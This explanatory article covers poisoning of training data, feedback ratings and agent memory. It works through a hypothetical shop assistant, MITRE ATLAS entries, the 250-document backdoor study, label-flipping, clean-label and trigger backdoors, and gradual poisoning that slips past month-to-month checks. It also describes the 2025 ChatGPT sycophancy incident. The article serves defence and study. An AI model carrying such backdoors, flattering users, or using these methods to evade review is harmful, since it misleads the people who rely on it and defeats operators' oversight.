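# Poisoned memory and training data: how they cause drift and harmful feedback loops in deployed AI systems

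## What do drift, poisoning and feedback loops mean in a deployed AI system?

In machine learning, drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in how the model behaves. Poisoning is deliberate tampering with what an AI system learns from or reads, done to change its later behaviour. Poisoning can cause drift in systems that keep taking in new examples, user ratings or their own notes after release, because anyone who can write to those inputs can change what the system does without touching its code. A feedback loop forms when the system's outputs affect the data, ratings or notes that it later learns from or reads. This loop can make a small shift persist long after the tampering has stopped.

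An online shop might use a language model as a support assistant that drafts replies to customers, which staff accept, edit or reject. Each month, the shop retrains the model on recent conversations. The assistant can also look up orders and issue small refunds, which makes it an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through software tools. Before each conversation, it reads the notes it wrote about the customer last time. These notes are its agent memory, the text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Storing them doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

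The shop is invented, but companies do run systems like this. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a support assistant at Airbnb that shows a human support worker (the "agent" of the title) two candidate replies. The worker marks the better one, records whether they used it, scores the documents behind it and flags missing knowledge. Airbnb uses these annotations in the next round of training, then puts the retrained models back into service. The pilot covered 40 workers and more than 5,000 cases, and cut the update cycle from three months to weeks. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA improved an assistant for over 30,000 employees using 495 negative feedback samples from three months of use.

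Such loops are useful because a model that is never updated becomes less accurate as the world changes. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which static models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even with document retrieval.

### What changes when data drift

Write X for what comes in (a customer's message, with the order details) and Y for the correct response, here just "refund" or "no refund". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pairing of the two, for instance how often a late-parcel complaint arrives and deserves a refund. It splits into two factors:

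P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is how common each kind of message is. P(Y|X) is the probability of each correct response once the message is known.

Suppose a fifth of messages concern late parcels, and the shop's policy makes a refund correct for 70% of those and for 10% of everything else. Refunds are then correct in 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22% of all cases. Now a courier strike doubles the share of late-parcel messages to 40%. P(X) has changed and the policy has not. This is a change in inputs, which the literature variously calls data drift, covariate shift or virtual drift. Refunds are now correct in 34% of cases, so the label frequencies P(Y) have moved as well, purely as a by-product. (A change in P(Y) goes by the name of label shift. Some definitions add that the messages behind each label must keep looking the same, and under that condition P(Y|X) generally moves too.)

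Suppose instead that there is no strike, but the shop changes its policy so that refunds are correct for 30% of late parcels and 20% of everything else. The overall rate is again 22% (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2). Monitoring message types and refund totals would not reveal the change, but the old model is now wrong about both kinds of message. This change over time in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct outputs, is concept drift in the strict sense.

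Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use, and many writers use "concept drift" to cover all of it. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explicitly defines concept drift as any change in P(X,Y), whether it comes from P(X), P(Y|X) or both. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for drift detection, notes the lack of consensus and reserves the term for changes in P(Y|X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" when the inputs change but the class probabilities for each input do not. The strict sense is worth keeping because the two kinds of change need different repairs. The old examples are still correct after the strike, and the shop may only need more of one kind, but many of them are wrong after the policy change.

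### Poisoning can leave the world unchanged

Training data poisoning means adding, removing or altering the data, labels or feedback a model learns from in order to change its behaviour. It can happen without any change in the world. Suppose Q(X,Y) is the distribution of examples in the shop's training store. When the shop collects data honestly, Q follows P with some delay, but poisoning pulls Q away from P.

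Suppose a data store holds 1,000 late-parcel cases, 700 of them correctly labelled "refund", and somebody adds 250 false cases labelled "no refund", a large number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Now only 700 of the 1,250 cases, or 56%, are labelled "refund", while the shop's actual policy still grants refunds for 70% of late parcels. The concept hasn't changed, but a model retrained on these cases will tend to move away from it.

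The training process has access only to Q, so a shift in Q(Y|X) has the same effect on the learner whatever caused it. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) similarly notes that "criterion drift", which comes from the algorithm's own choices, affects learning in the same way as real concept drift even though the data distribution has not changed.

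Adversarial drift is a shift in the data or in a model's behaviour that an attacker causes on purpose, whether or not the world has changed. This term is also used loosely. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, use it for false data that imitate concept drift in a stream from which a model is learning. If the stream was stable, the model adapts to a change that never happened. If a real change was under way, the false data contradict it and slow or cancel the model's adaptation. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses nearly the same term for an attacker who probes a deployed classifier and then changes the inputs he sends it, roughly as a spammer rewords his mail. In this case the inputs really have changed, and nobody has tampered with the training data.

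"Drift" has an even broader meaning for agents, because an agent's behaviour can drift while its model's weights stay the same. The shop assistant's replies depend on its weights, the customer's message and any notes it retrieves. Retraining changes the weights, whereas a false note changes only the retrieved text, but that can be enough to change the assistant's reply to the same message.

### The three places where poison can sit

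**Training data.** The shop trains on past conversations, so every customer contributes to its training set, along with the staff and any outside supplier of data. A false example affects the model at each retraining that includes it. Deleting it from the stored data does not by itself undo its effect on the weights, and the weights do not expire. Good training practice can also keep a false example in use for longer. Zhao and colleagues got better retrieval by continuing from the previous version of the model on a mix of old and new annotations than by training on new data alone. Precision among the top eight documents was 8% higher on historical data and 4% higher on recent data. This method would also retrain the model on any poisoned example among the old annotations.

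Feedback ratings are also training data under the definition above, but other people write them. In a public chatbot, anyone with access to the thumbs-up button can submit one. At Airbnb, employees write annotations, which are then reviewed and filtered; the filter removed 34.5% of examples before they reached the model that writes replies. A rating lasts as long as the company reuses it, and its effect on the model's weights can last longer. False ratings make up a larger share of the data when there are fewer ratings in total. If 50 of NVIDIA's 495 negative samples had been false, they would have made up about a tenth of those samples, though only employees could submit them.

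**Memory or a retrieval store.** In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) separate short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which the agent reads again later. Long-term memory may hold facts (this customer prefers email), experiences (what the agent did last time and how it turned out) or procedures (steps the agent loads and follows). They regard false entries in procedures as the most damaging, because procedures directly control what the agent does.

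Only the agent writes to this memory directly, but it bases its notes on web pages, emails, documents and tool output, so anyone who writes those texts can indirectly influence what it stores. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that influences its later sessions. It differs from ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads during a task. As Dash and colleagues point out, an injected instruction has to be present each time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

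*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a user preference may misdirect every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

Operators can often set how long a memory entry is kept. AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, a manual page for an agent service that Amazon has since closed to new customers, describes a retention period that the operator can set from 1 to 365 days. In kagent, another agent product, memories expire after 15 days by default, according to its *Agent Memory* documentation. Unlike weights, these entries can be read and deleted one at a time if the product allows it.

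The number of users that poisoned data can affect also varies. The Amazon service keeps a separate memory for each user, while a retrieval store, the document collection that an assistant searches before answering, usually serves all users. A false document stays in the store until someone corrects or removes it.

Some companies already try to change what other people's AI assistants remember. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that were meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts were in links from emails, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, so we can infer little from the count about how often they worked.

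### One turn of a feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of a feedback loop from dynamical systems theory. A system is closed-loop if its output returns as an input to one of its parts, and open-loop otherwise. The paper classifies loops by the part that a decision affects: who uses the system, what those people are like, which of their features it records, how their cases turn out, or which cases enter the training set.

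The shop has a slow feedback loop that runs through the model's weights. The assistant drafts a reply, a hurried employee accepts it, and the conversation is stored as a good example. Next month's model is trained on it and drafts more replies like it. The loop exists because the stored data depend on the draft. If the shop retrained only on a random sample of cases that staff had answered without seeing any draft, old data would still shape the new model, but this loop would be gone. Pagan and colleagues likewise find no loop through the model when the data added for retraining do not depend on the decisions.

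The fast loop runs through memory and takes one session. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, let M<sub>t−1</sub> be the memory left by the previous session and x<sub>t</sub> the new request. A retrieval step ρ picks out the relevant notes, the agent does its work, and an update step U writes the session's record τ<sub>t</sub> (the request, the actions, their results and the reply) back into memory:

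c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose a customer lies once, and the lie puts a false note in M<sub>1</sub> that this customer never has to return goods before a refund. In session 2 the customer asks for a refund, the retrieved text c<sub>2</sub> includes the note, and the assistant pays without requiring a return. The record τ<sub>2</sub> now contains a real refund made without a return, and U may store it as a precedent. If it does, the assistant can retrieve both the false note and an accurate record of the refund it caused in session 3, and the two entries will agree.

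Each pass around the loop multiplies such an error by a factor called the loop gain. The error grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Loops can do harm without an attacker, and they can also do good. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users who received no recommendation left a platform, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. In another simulation, the loop fed accurate new observations back into the system, and an initial measurement bias against one group shrank.

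### Accident or attack

In a well-documented accident involving user feedback, an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, highlights OpenAI's statement that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI's explanation involves no attacker, but a group of users who wanted to make the model more flattering might have used the same ratings to do it.

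Some cases fall in between. Pagan and colleagues use "adversarial feedback loop" for people who respond strategically to a system's decisions, such as applicants who prepare for an admission test without becoming better qualified. Customers who mention a lawyer because they have discovered that it gets them a refund would be doing much the same. They would be shifting the data on purpose, but to get a refund rather than to corrupt the model.

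Suppose the shop's assistant starts refusing refunds in June that it should grant. The shop may have loosened its policy in May while the model still follows the old one, which is concept drift. Staff may have approved a month of bad drafts without careful review, creating an accidental feedback loop. A competitor may have planted false cases, or a memory shared by all sessions may contain one bad note. A graph of wrong refusals could look the same in all four cases, and Korycki and Krawczyk judged in 2020 that existing drift detectors could not distinguish real drift from adversarial drift.

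Two comparisons would narrow down the cause. If the errors stop when engineers run the assistant with an empty memory, the memory is the cause. If they persist, and last month's version makes the same errors on the same messages, retraining probably isn't the cause and the policy is the first thing to check. Neither comparison shows intent. To judge that, somebody has to find out who wrote the offending entry, and even knowing the author may not be enough, because every company that Microsoft caught was a real business promoting itself.

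## What is training data poisoning, and how little data does it need?

In the shop example, the attacker's 250 false cases made up a fifth of the late-parcel data. Few attackers could write a fifth of what a company trains on, but some behaviours require much less. In October 2025, researchers reported that an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in language models with about 250 documents, even in the largest model they tested, which had trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends on what he wants the model to do, and probably also on how much clean data covers the same cases.

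### How the ATLAS catalogue defines the attack

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes and updates *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they do it), and includes defences and case studies. It lists training data poisoning as technique AML.T0020.

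MITRE rewrote this entry on 31 July 2026. The older text is still in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, under the title *Poison Training Data*. It describes attackers who modify a dataset or its labels to embed a vulnerability that a trigger in a later input activates. The new entry, "Training Data Poisoning", defines the attack more broadly. Attackers may add, remove or modify samples, alter labels or annotations, or "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". The results may include targeted errors, bias, unsafe behaviour and poorer performance, as well as backdoors.

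The new wording suits systems that keep learning after release. The older text describes a flaw that stays dormant until triggered, but a poisoned support assistant might just get worse at ordinary refund requests. The older text also describes the attacker as modifying a dataset, but someone who submits false ratings may never touch one. MITRE now adds that the behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible.

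MITRE has also changed how it classifies the technique. Older copies of the entry, in PromptRiskDB and in Wiz's *Poison AI training data*, list two tactics, Resource Development (preparing the means for an attack) and Persistence (keeping a foothold in a system). The July 2026 release lists only Persistence. The maturity rating is still "Realized", above "Feasible" and "Demonstrated", because people have poisoned training data in real incidents. The rating doesn't imply that anyone has planted a backdoor in a commercial language model.

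Several other ATLAS entries overlap with this one. The table gives their tactics and ratings in the July 2026 release.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Changes the data, labels or feedback a model learns from | Persistence | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Changes a model's weights, directly or through training | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated |
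| Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Feeds a model hostile data so that it performs worse and people lose confidence in it | Impact | Realized |
| Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) | Spoils part of a dataset so that its users trust it less and waste time on repairs | Impact | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) | Puts a poisoned dataset where others may download it | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
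| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Gets hostile content into the memory a language model keeps between sessions | Persistence | Demonstrated |

The two "Erode" entries describe a result and AML.T0020 describes a way to reach it, so a single attack can fall under both. MITRE uses AML.T0020 and AML.T0031 for successive steps of the 2016 attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Memory poisoning and training data poisoning both come under the Persistence tactic because both leave something behind that affects later behaviour.

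MITRE ATLAS used to list publishing a poisoned dataset as a separate technique, AML.T0019. D3FEND still lists it as *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, but the July 2026 ATLAS file no longer contains it. AML.T0115.000, which MITRE created on the day it rewrote AML.T0020, now covers the same act. The new entry probably explains why AML.T0020 is no longer listed under the Resource Development tactic.

Other catalogues divide the subject differently. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has a single entry for "Data and Model Poisoning" in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications and covers memory poisoning in a separate list for agents. AI 100-2 (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, groups poisoning attacks largely by their aim: to make a model worse in general, make it wrong about particular inputs, or plant a backdoor.

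"Poisoned" can also mean that a download contains malware. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, describes a case on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. In May 2026, a repository containing a program that ran data-stealing software reached number one on the site's trending list. Vectra AI calls this artifact poisoning. It endangers anyone who runs the download, even if no model learns anything false.

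### How the poison gets in

An attacker can poison training data without breaking into a company's computers. Many AI projects rely on large public datasets, and MITRE's *Data*, another ATLAS entry, describes these as a way to attack the systems built on them. Companies with private data often hire outside services to label it, and an attacker can alter the labels at those services.

The VirusTotal case shows how little access an attacker may need. VirusTotal is a platform where people share suspicious files. In the case, which MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived on the platform within a short time. Their text strings were equivalent, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time.

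The researchers found that somebody had used a code-rewriting program to turn a ransomware file into "mutant" variants, then uploaded these to the platform. Most of the variants would not run, but several security vendors began to classify them as part of the ransomware family. According to MITRE, this poisoned the dataset that machine learning models use to identify the family.

The vendors labelled the files themselves, so the attacker did not have to. A file that won't run can't encrypt anything, so a model trained on such files might learn to recognise features that have little to do with what makes malware dangerous. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and gives no figure for how much any vendor's detection suffered. The case is good evidence that an outsider can add to the training data of security products, but much weaker evidence of how much harm this does.

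### Choosing data so that training does the rest

An attacker who poisons training data controls the model only indirectly. They choose some of the data, the training procedure sets the weights, and the weights determine the behaviour. Choosing the data is therefore an optimisation problem that contains another one, training the model.

Let D<sub>c</sub> be the clean data and D<sub>p</sub> the poison. Let θ stand for the model's weights, and let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the training loss, which is high when the model with weights θ gives a poor answer to input x, whose label is y. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss over all the data:

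θ\*(D<sub>p</sub>) = argmin<sub>θ</sub> Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over every (x, y) in D<sub>c</sub> ∪ D<sub>p</sub>

The attacker has his own loss A(θ), which is low when the model does what he wants. He can get only certain data into the training set, for instance no more than 250 documents. Call the collection of all the poison sets open to him S. His problem is then:

choose D<sub>p</sub> from S so that A(θ\*(D<sub>p</sub>)) is as small as possible

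The inner problem is ordinary training, which the company carries out for him. The outer problem is hard because, strictly speaking, each possible choice of poison needs its own training run. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has the further problem of keeping the model's behaviour normal on other inputs. For a large language model nobody can search all the options, so an attacker would have to guess, or try out his poison on a smaller stand-in model. (MITRE lists training such models among the ways attackers prepare.)

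A very small model makes the problem simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the shop's model learns from ten past cases and uses only the number of days each parcel was late. Parcels that were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 days late got no refund, and parcels 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 days late got one. The model averages each group to get 3 and 9 days, then puts its decision boundary halfway between them, at 6 days. A parcel 7 days late therefore gets a refund.

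**Label flipping.** Suppose an attacker can change two labels and wants the model to refuse more refunds. He relabels the cases at 7 and 8 days as "no refund". The averages become 4.3 and 10, and the boundary moves to about 7.1 days, so a parcel 7 days late no longer gets a refund. If he had relabelled the cases at 10 and 11 days instead, the boundary would have moved only to about 6.6, and no decision would have changed because the shop counts in whole days. Flipping 7 and 8 solves the outer problem because no other pair pushes the boundary as high.

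In **clean-label poisoning**, every label is correct, and the attacker influences the model through the inputs he chooses. Suppose he makes one genuine claim for a parcel that was 25 days late, and the shop rightly labels it "refund". The average for refunds rises to 11.7 days and the boundary to about 7.3 days. The customer whose parcel is 7 days late is again denied a refund, but this time an employee who checked all eleven labels would find nothing wrong. Averages are very sensitive to extreme values, so one case has far more influence here than it would have on most real models.

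A **backdoor** is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Suppose the shop's model can also detect an odd phrase in a message. The attacker adds a few cases that contain the phrase, all labelled "refund" no matter how late the parcel was. Honest customers never use the phrase, so no honest case contradicts the attacker's. If the model can treat the phrase separately, the added cases should barely change its decisions on other messages, and tests on ordinary messages would then miss the backdoor.

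These terms can overlap. A backdoor is something an attacker achieves, and he may get there with false labels or with correct ones.

### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

Pretraining, the first stage of training for most language models, uses a huge body of general text, much of it from the public web. Earlier research on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models looked relatively safe, because they usually train on more text and an attacker could not realistically control the same percentage of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the 2025 study.

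In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

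The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text, the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

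The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, but this made little difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents.

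In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the samples. At any of these rates, the model learned the behaviour about equally well after seeing the same number of poisoned examples. However, when a single training batch contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that crowding the poison into fewer batches gives it fewer of these updates.

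The third set of experiments is more relevant to a shop that can only adjust a finished model, because it tested poisoning during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, rather than during pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, how often the attack worked still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. Both models are far weaker than the assistants of 2026.

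The poisoned Llama model was hard to tell from a clean one. It still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, rarely reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, and scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents while the larger training set offers more places to insert them. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

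The experiments placed the poison directly in the training set, so they didn't test whether it would have passed the filters that developers apply to web text. A quality filter could probably catch long runs of random tokens, but it might miss poison written in fluent prose. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much bigger ones is an extrapolation. The behaviours were also narrow, and the experiments don't establish whether a more complicated one, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in a particular context, would need more poisoned examples.

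### Does a backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives this stage, and they say they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

After planting the language-switching backdoor, the researchers continued pretraining on clean text. The attack slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 further steps. Each version had worked almost every time at the start, but the rate of decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, the researchers did not propose a rule for how mixing affects the decline.

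They call the earlier evidence inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors planted during pretraining to make models produce gibberish survived both instruction training and training on human preferences. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but they inserted the backdoors after pretraining.

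This uncertainty matters most for poison on the public web, which has to survive everything a developer does afterwards. It is less reassuring for the shop, because the assistant is trained on last month's conversations in the final stage before it goes back to customers, and no later stage would remove a backdoor. Further clean retraining might weaken the backdoor over the following months, but an attacker who is still a customer can submit more examples in the meantime. The finding that the number of examples matters most also applies to poison mixed randomly into the fine-tuning data. An attacker who spreads his examples over many retrainings also chooses their order.

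### Medical misinformation at 0.001% of tokens

An attacker may want a model to repeat a false health claim to everybody, rather than only when a trigger appears. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Vectra AI reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made the resulting models more likely to pass on medical errors.

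Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the research, told NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data". Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a structured database of relationships between facts. This method checks the model's output, so nobody has to find the poison in the training data, but it can only cover relationships already in the database.

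This 0.001% is hard to compare with the 0.00016% in the study by Souly and colleagues because they are percentages of different datasets. In the training text for their 13-billion-parameter model, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as their 250 poisoned documents contained. For their smallest model, it would be 120,000 tokens, less than a third of what the documents contained. The attacks also had different goals. One made a model somewhat more likely to make medical errors, which is a matter of degree, while the gibberish backdoor had a clear threshold for success.

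### When the number matters and when the proportion does

Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean text did so little to protect the larger models partly because these models can learn from fewer examples. The toy backdoor suggests that another reason may be that clean text without the trigger doesn't train the model to unlearn its response to the trigger. Adding 20 times as much of this text makes the poison rarer but adds no examples that contradict it.

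Similarly, the clean data that grew a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments consisted of harmless instructions. The training sets always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests paired with refusals, and none of the refused requests contained the trigger. The results therefore show that a backdoor withstands dilution by unrelated data, but not whether it would survive many examples of the model behaving properly despite the trigger. A defender can't easily add such examples without knowing the trigger.

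False claims about ordinary matters are different, because honest examples do contradict them. Among 1,000 honest cases, the shop's 250 false cases lowered the refund rate for late parcels from 70% to 56%. Among 100,000, they would lower it only to 69.8%, and a model that learns this rate from its data would hardly change. The proportion of false cases should therefore matter a great deal here. The same should apply to a false medical claim that competes with thousands of accurate pages about the same treatment.

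But the effect of poison depends on its share of the examples on the same question, which can be high even when it is a tiny part of the whole dataset. This can happen with a rare drug that few people have written about. Or if the shop launched a product last week and has eight past cases about it, an attacker needs to add only eight more to supply half of the cases the assistant learns from about that product.

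## How can an attacker drag a model that keeps retraining?

Regular retraining is the usual way to correct drift, but it also lets an attacker who can't change a model much at once change it a little many times. If a company compares each new version only with the previous one, a series of small shifts can pass a check that would have stopped the same total shift made in one step.

Suppose the shop releases a new version of its assistant only if its refund rate for late parcels is within 2 percentage points of last month's version. In the earlier example, 250 false cases added to 1,000 honest ones lowered this rate from 70% to 56%, so that version would fail the check. A more patient attacker adds 29 false cases in the first month, which lowers the rate to 68%, and slightly more each month after that, up to 42 in the seventh. By then the attacker has added nearly 250 cases and the rate is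 about 56%, but every version has passed the check.

Comparing against the version from before the attack would reveal the full drop. But it would also trigger an alarm whenever the shop really changed its refund policy, so the shop has good reason to keep updating its baseline.

The example assumes that the model reproduces the refund rate in its data and that no honest cases arrive during the seven months. In practice, honest cases would keep arriving and pull the rate back up. How far an attacker can shift the model depends largely on how strongly they do this and on how quickly old data loses its influence. Both effects can be calculated exactly for one very simple learner.

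### Dragging a running mean

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags whatever lies too far from them. This detector monitors requests to a web server. It represents each request as a point in space, keeps the mean c of the points it has learned from, and accepts a new point x if it lies within distance R of c. It then updates c using every point it accepts.

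The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request A that lies outside this radius. He can't alter the stored data, but he can send his own requests. The analysis also assumes he knows the current mean, a cautious assumption common in security research.

The attacker's best move is to send a harmless request exactly R from the mean, in the direction of A. The detector would reject anything farther away, and anything closer would move the mean less. Once the mean has moved, he sends the next request exactly R from the new mean.

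Suppose the detector starts with n honest points and keeps all its history. When the k-th poisoned point x<sub>k</sub> arrives, the old mean c<sub>k−1</sub> summarises n + k − 1 points, so the new mean is

c<sub>k</sub> = [(n + k − 1) · c<sub>k−1</sub> + x<sub>k</sub>] / (n + k) = c<sub>k−1</sub> + (x<sub>k</sub> − c<sub>k−1</sub>) / (n + k)

The distance from c<sub>k−1</sub> to x<sub>k</sub> is R, so the k-th poisoned point shifts the mean by R/(n + k). With 1,000 starting points, the first shifts it by R/1,001 and the thousandth by only R/2,000, because by then the detector has twice as much history. After i poisoned points, the total shift D<sub>i</sub>, measured in radii, is

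D<sub>i</sub> = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Turning this around gives the number of points an attacker needs for a shift of D radii:

i ≥ n · (e<sup>D</sup> − 1)

For n = 1,000, shifting the mean by one radius takes about 1,720 poisoned points, which is enough to make the detector accept a request that was originally two radii from the mean. A shift of three radii takes about 19,090. Each further radius multiplies the total number of stored points by e (about 2.72), so the number of poisoned points needed grows exponentially. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later proved it in another way.

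### Forgetting makes the attack cheaper

A detector that keeps all its past data also works poorly, because it adapts too slowly when honest traffic changes. Suppose it has stored 1,000 points when honest traffic shifts by half a radius and stays there. After 1,000 more honest requests, its mean has moved only a quarter of a radius, because half of the stored points are out of date. If it had kept only the latest 1,000 points, its mean would have moved the full half radius.

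Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors with a fixed number of points, n, in which each new point displaces something old. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the new point replaces a copy of the current mean. The divisor then stays at n instead of growing to n + k, and every poisoned point shifts the mean by the same R/n:

D<sub>i</sub> = i/n

With a window of 1,000 points, an attacker needs 1,000 points to drag the detector one radius and 3,000 to drag it three. If the detector discards a random old point instead, the result is the same on average.

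A company that retrains on recent data would more naturally discard the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent, and the number of points the attacker needs still grows roughly linearly with distance, but a short calculation suggests that the attacker moves the mean faster. The first points discarded are legitimate ones, which on average lie at the original centre. Each replacement therefore shifts the mean by R plus the distance it has already moved, all divided by n. At that rate, the attacker needs only about 690 points to move the mean by the first radius.

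The researchers also tested a rule that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which might be expected to preserve the variety of the honest data. In simulations, the number of points the attacker needed still grew only in proportion to the distance the model moved, and the attack was faster when the data had more dimensions. On real web requests, with a training set of 250, the attack moved at about half the speed predicted by the simple formula. Even so, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the original points, or fewer than 90 requests.

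### Honest data set a limit

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. On a busy site, honest requests arrive too, and each of them pulls the mean back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming points, and suppose the honest ones lie on average at the original centre. When the mean is D radii away from there, a poisoned point pushes it outward by 1/n of a radius, and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

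[ν − (1 − ν) · D] / n

This is positive at first, when D is small, and falls to zero when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov proved this bound for the expected shift. However long the attack continues, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% by at most 0.25 radii. A bigger window slows the attack but doesn't change this limit.

The table applies the three formulas to a detector with 1,000 points. The first shift, 0.18 radii, is about what the hardest attacks in the experiments required.

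| Shift of the mean | Poisoned points needed, all history kept | Poisoned points needed, fixed window | Share of traffic needed if honest points also arrive (fixed window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 R | about 200 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 R | about 1,720 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 R | about 6,390 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 R | about 19,090 | 3,000 | 75% |

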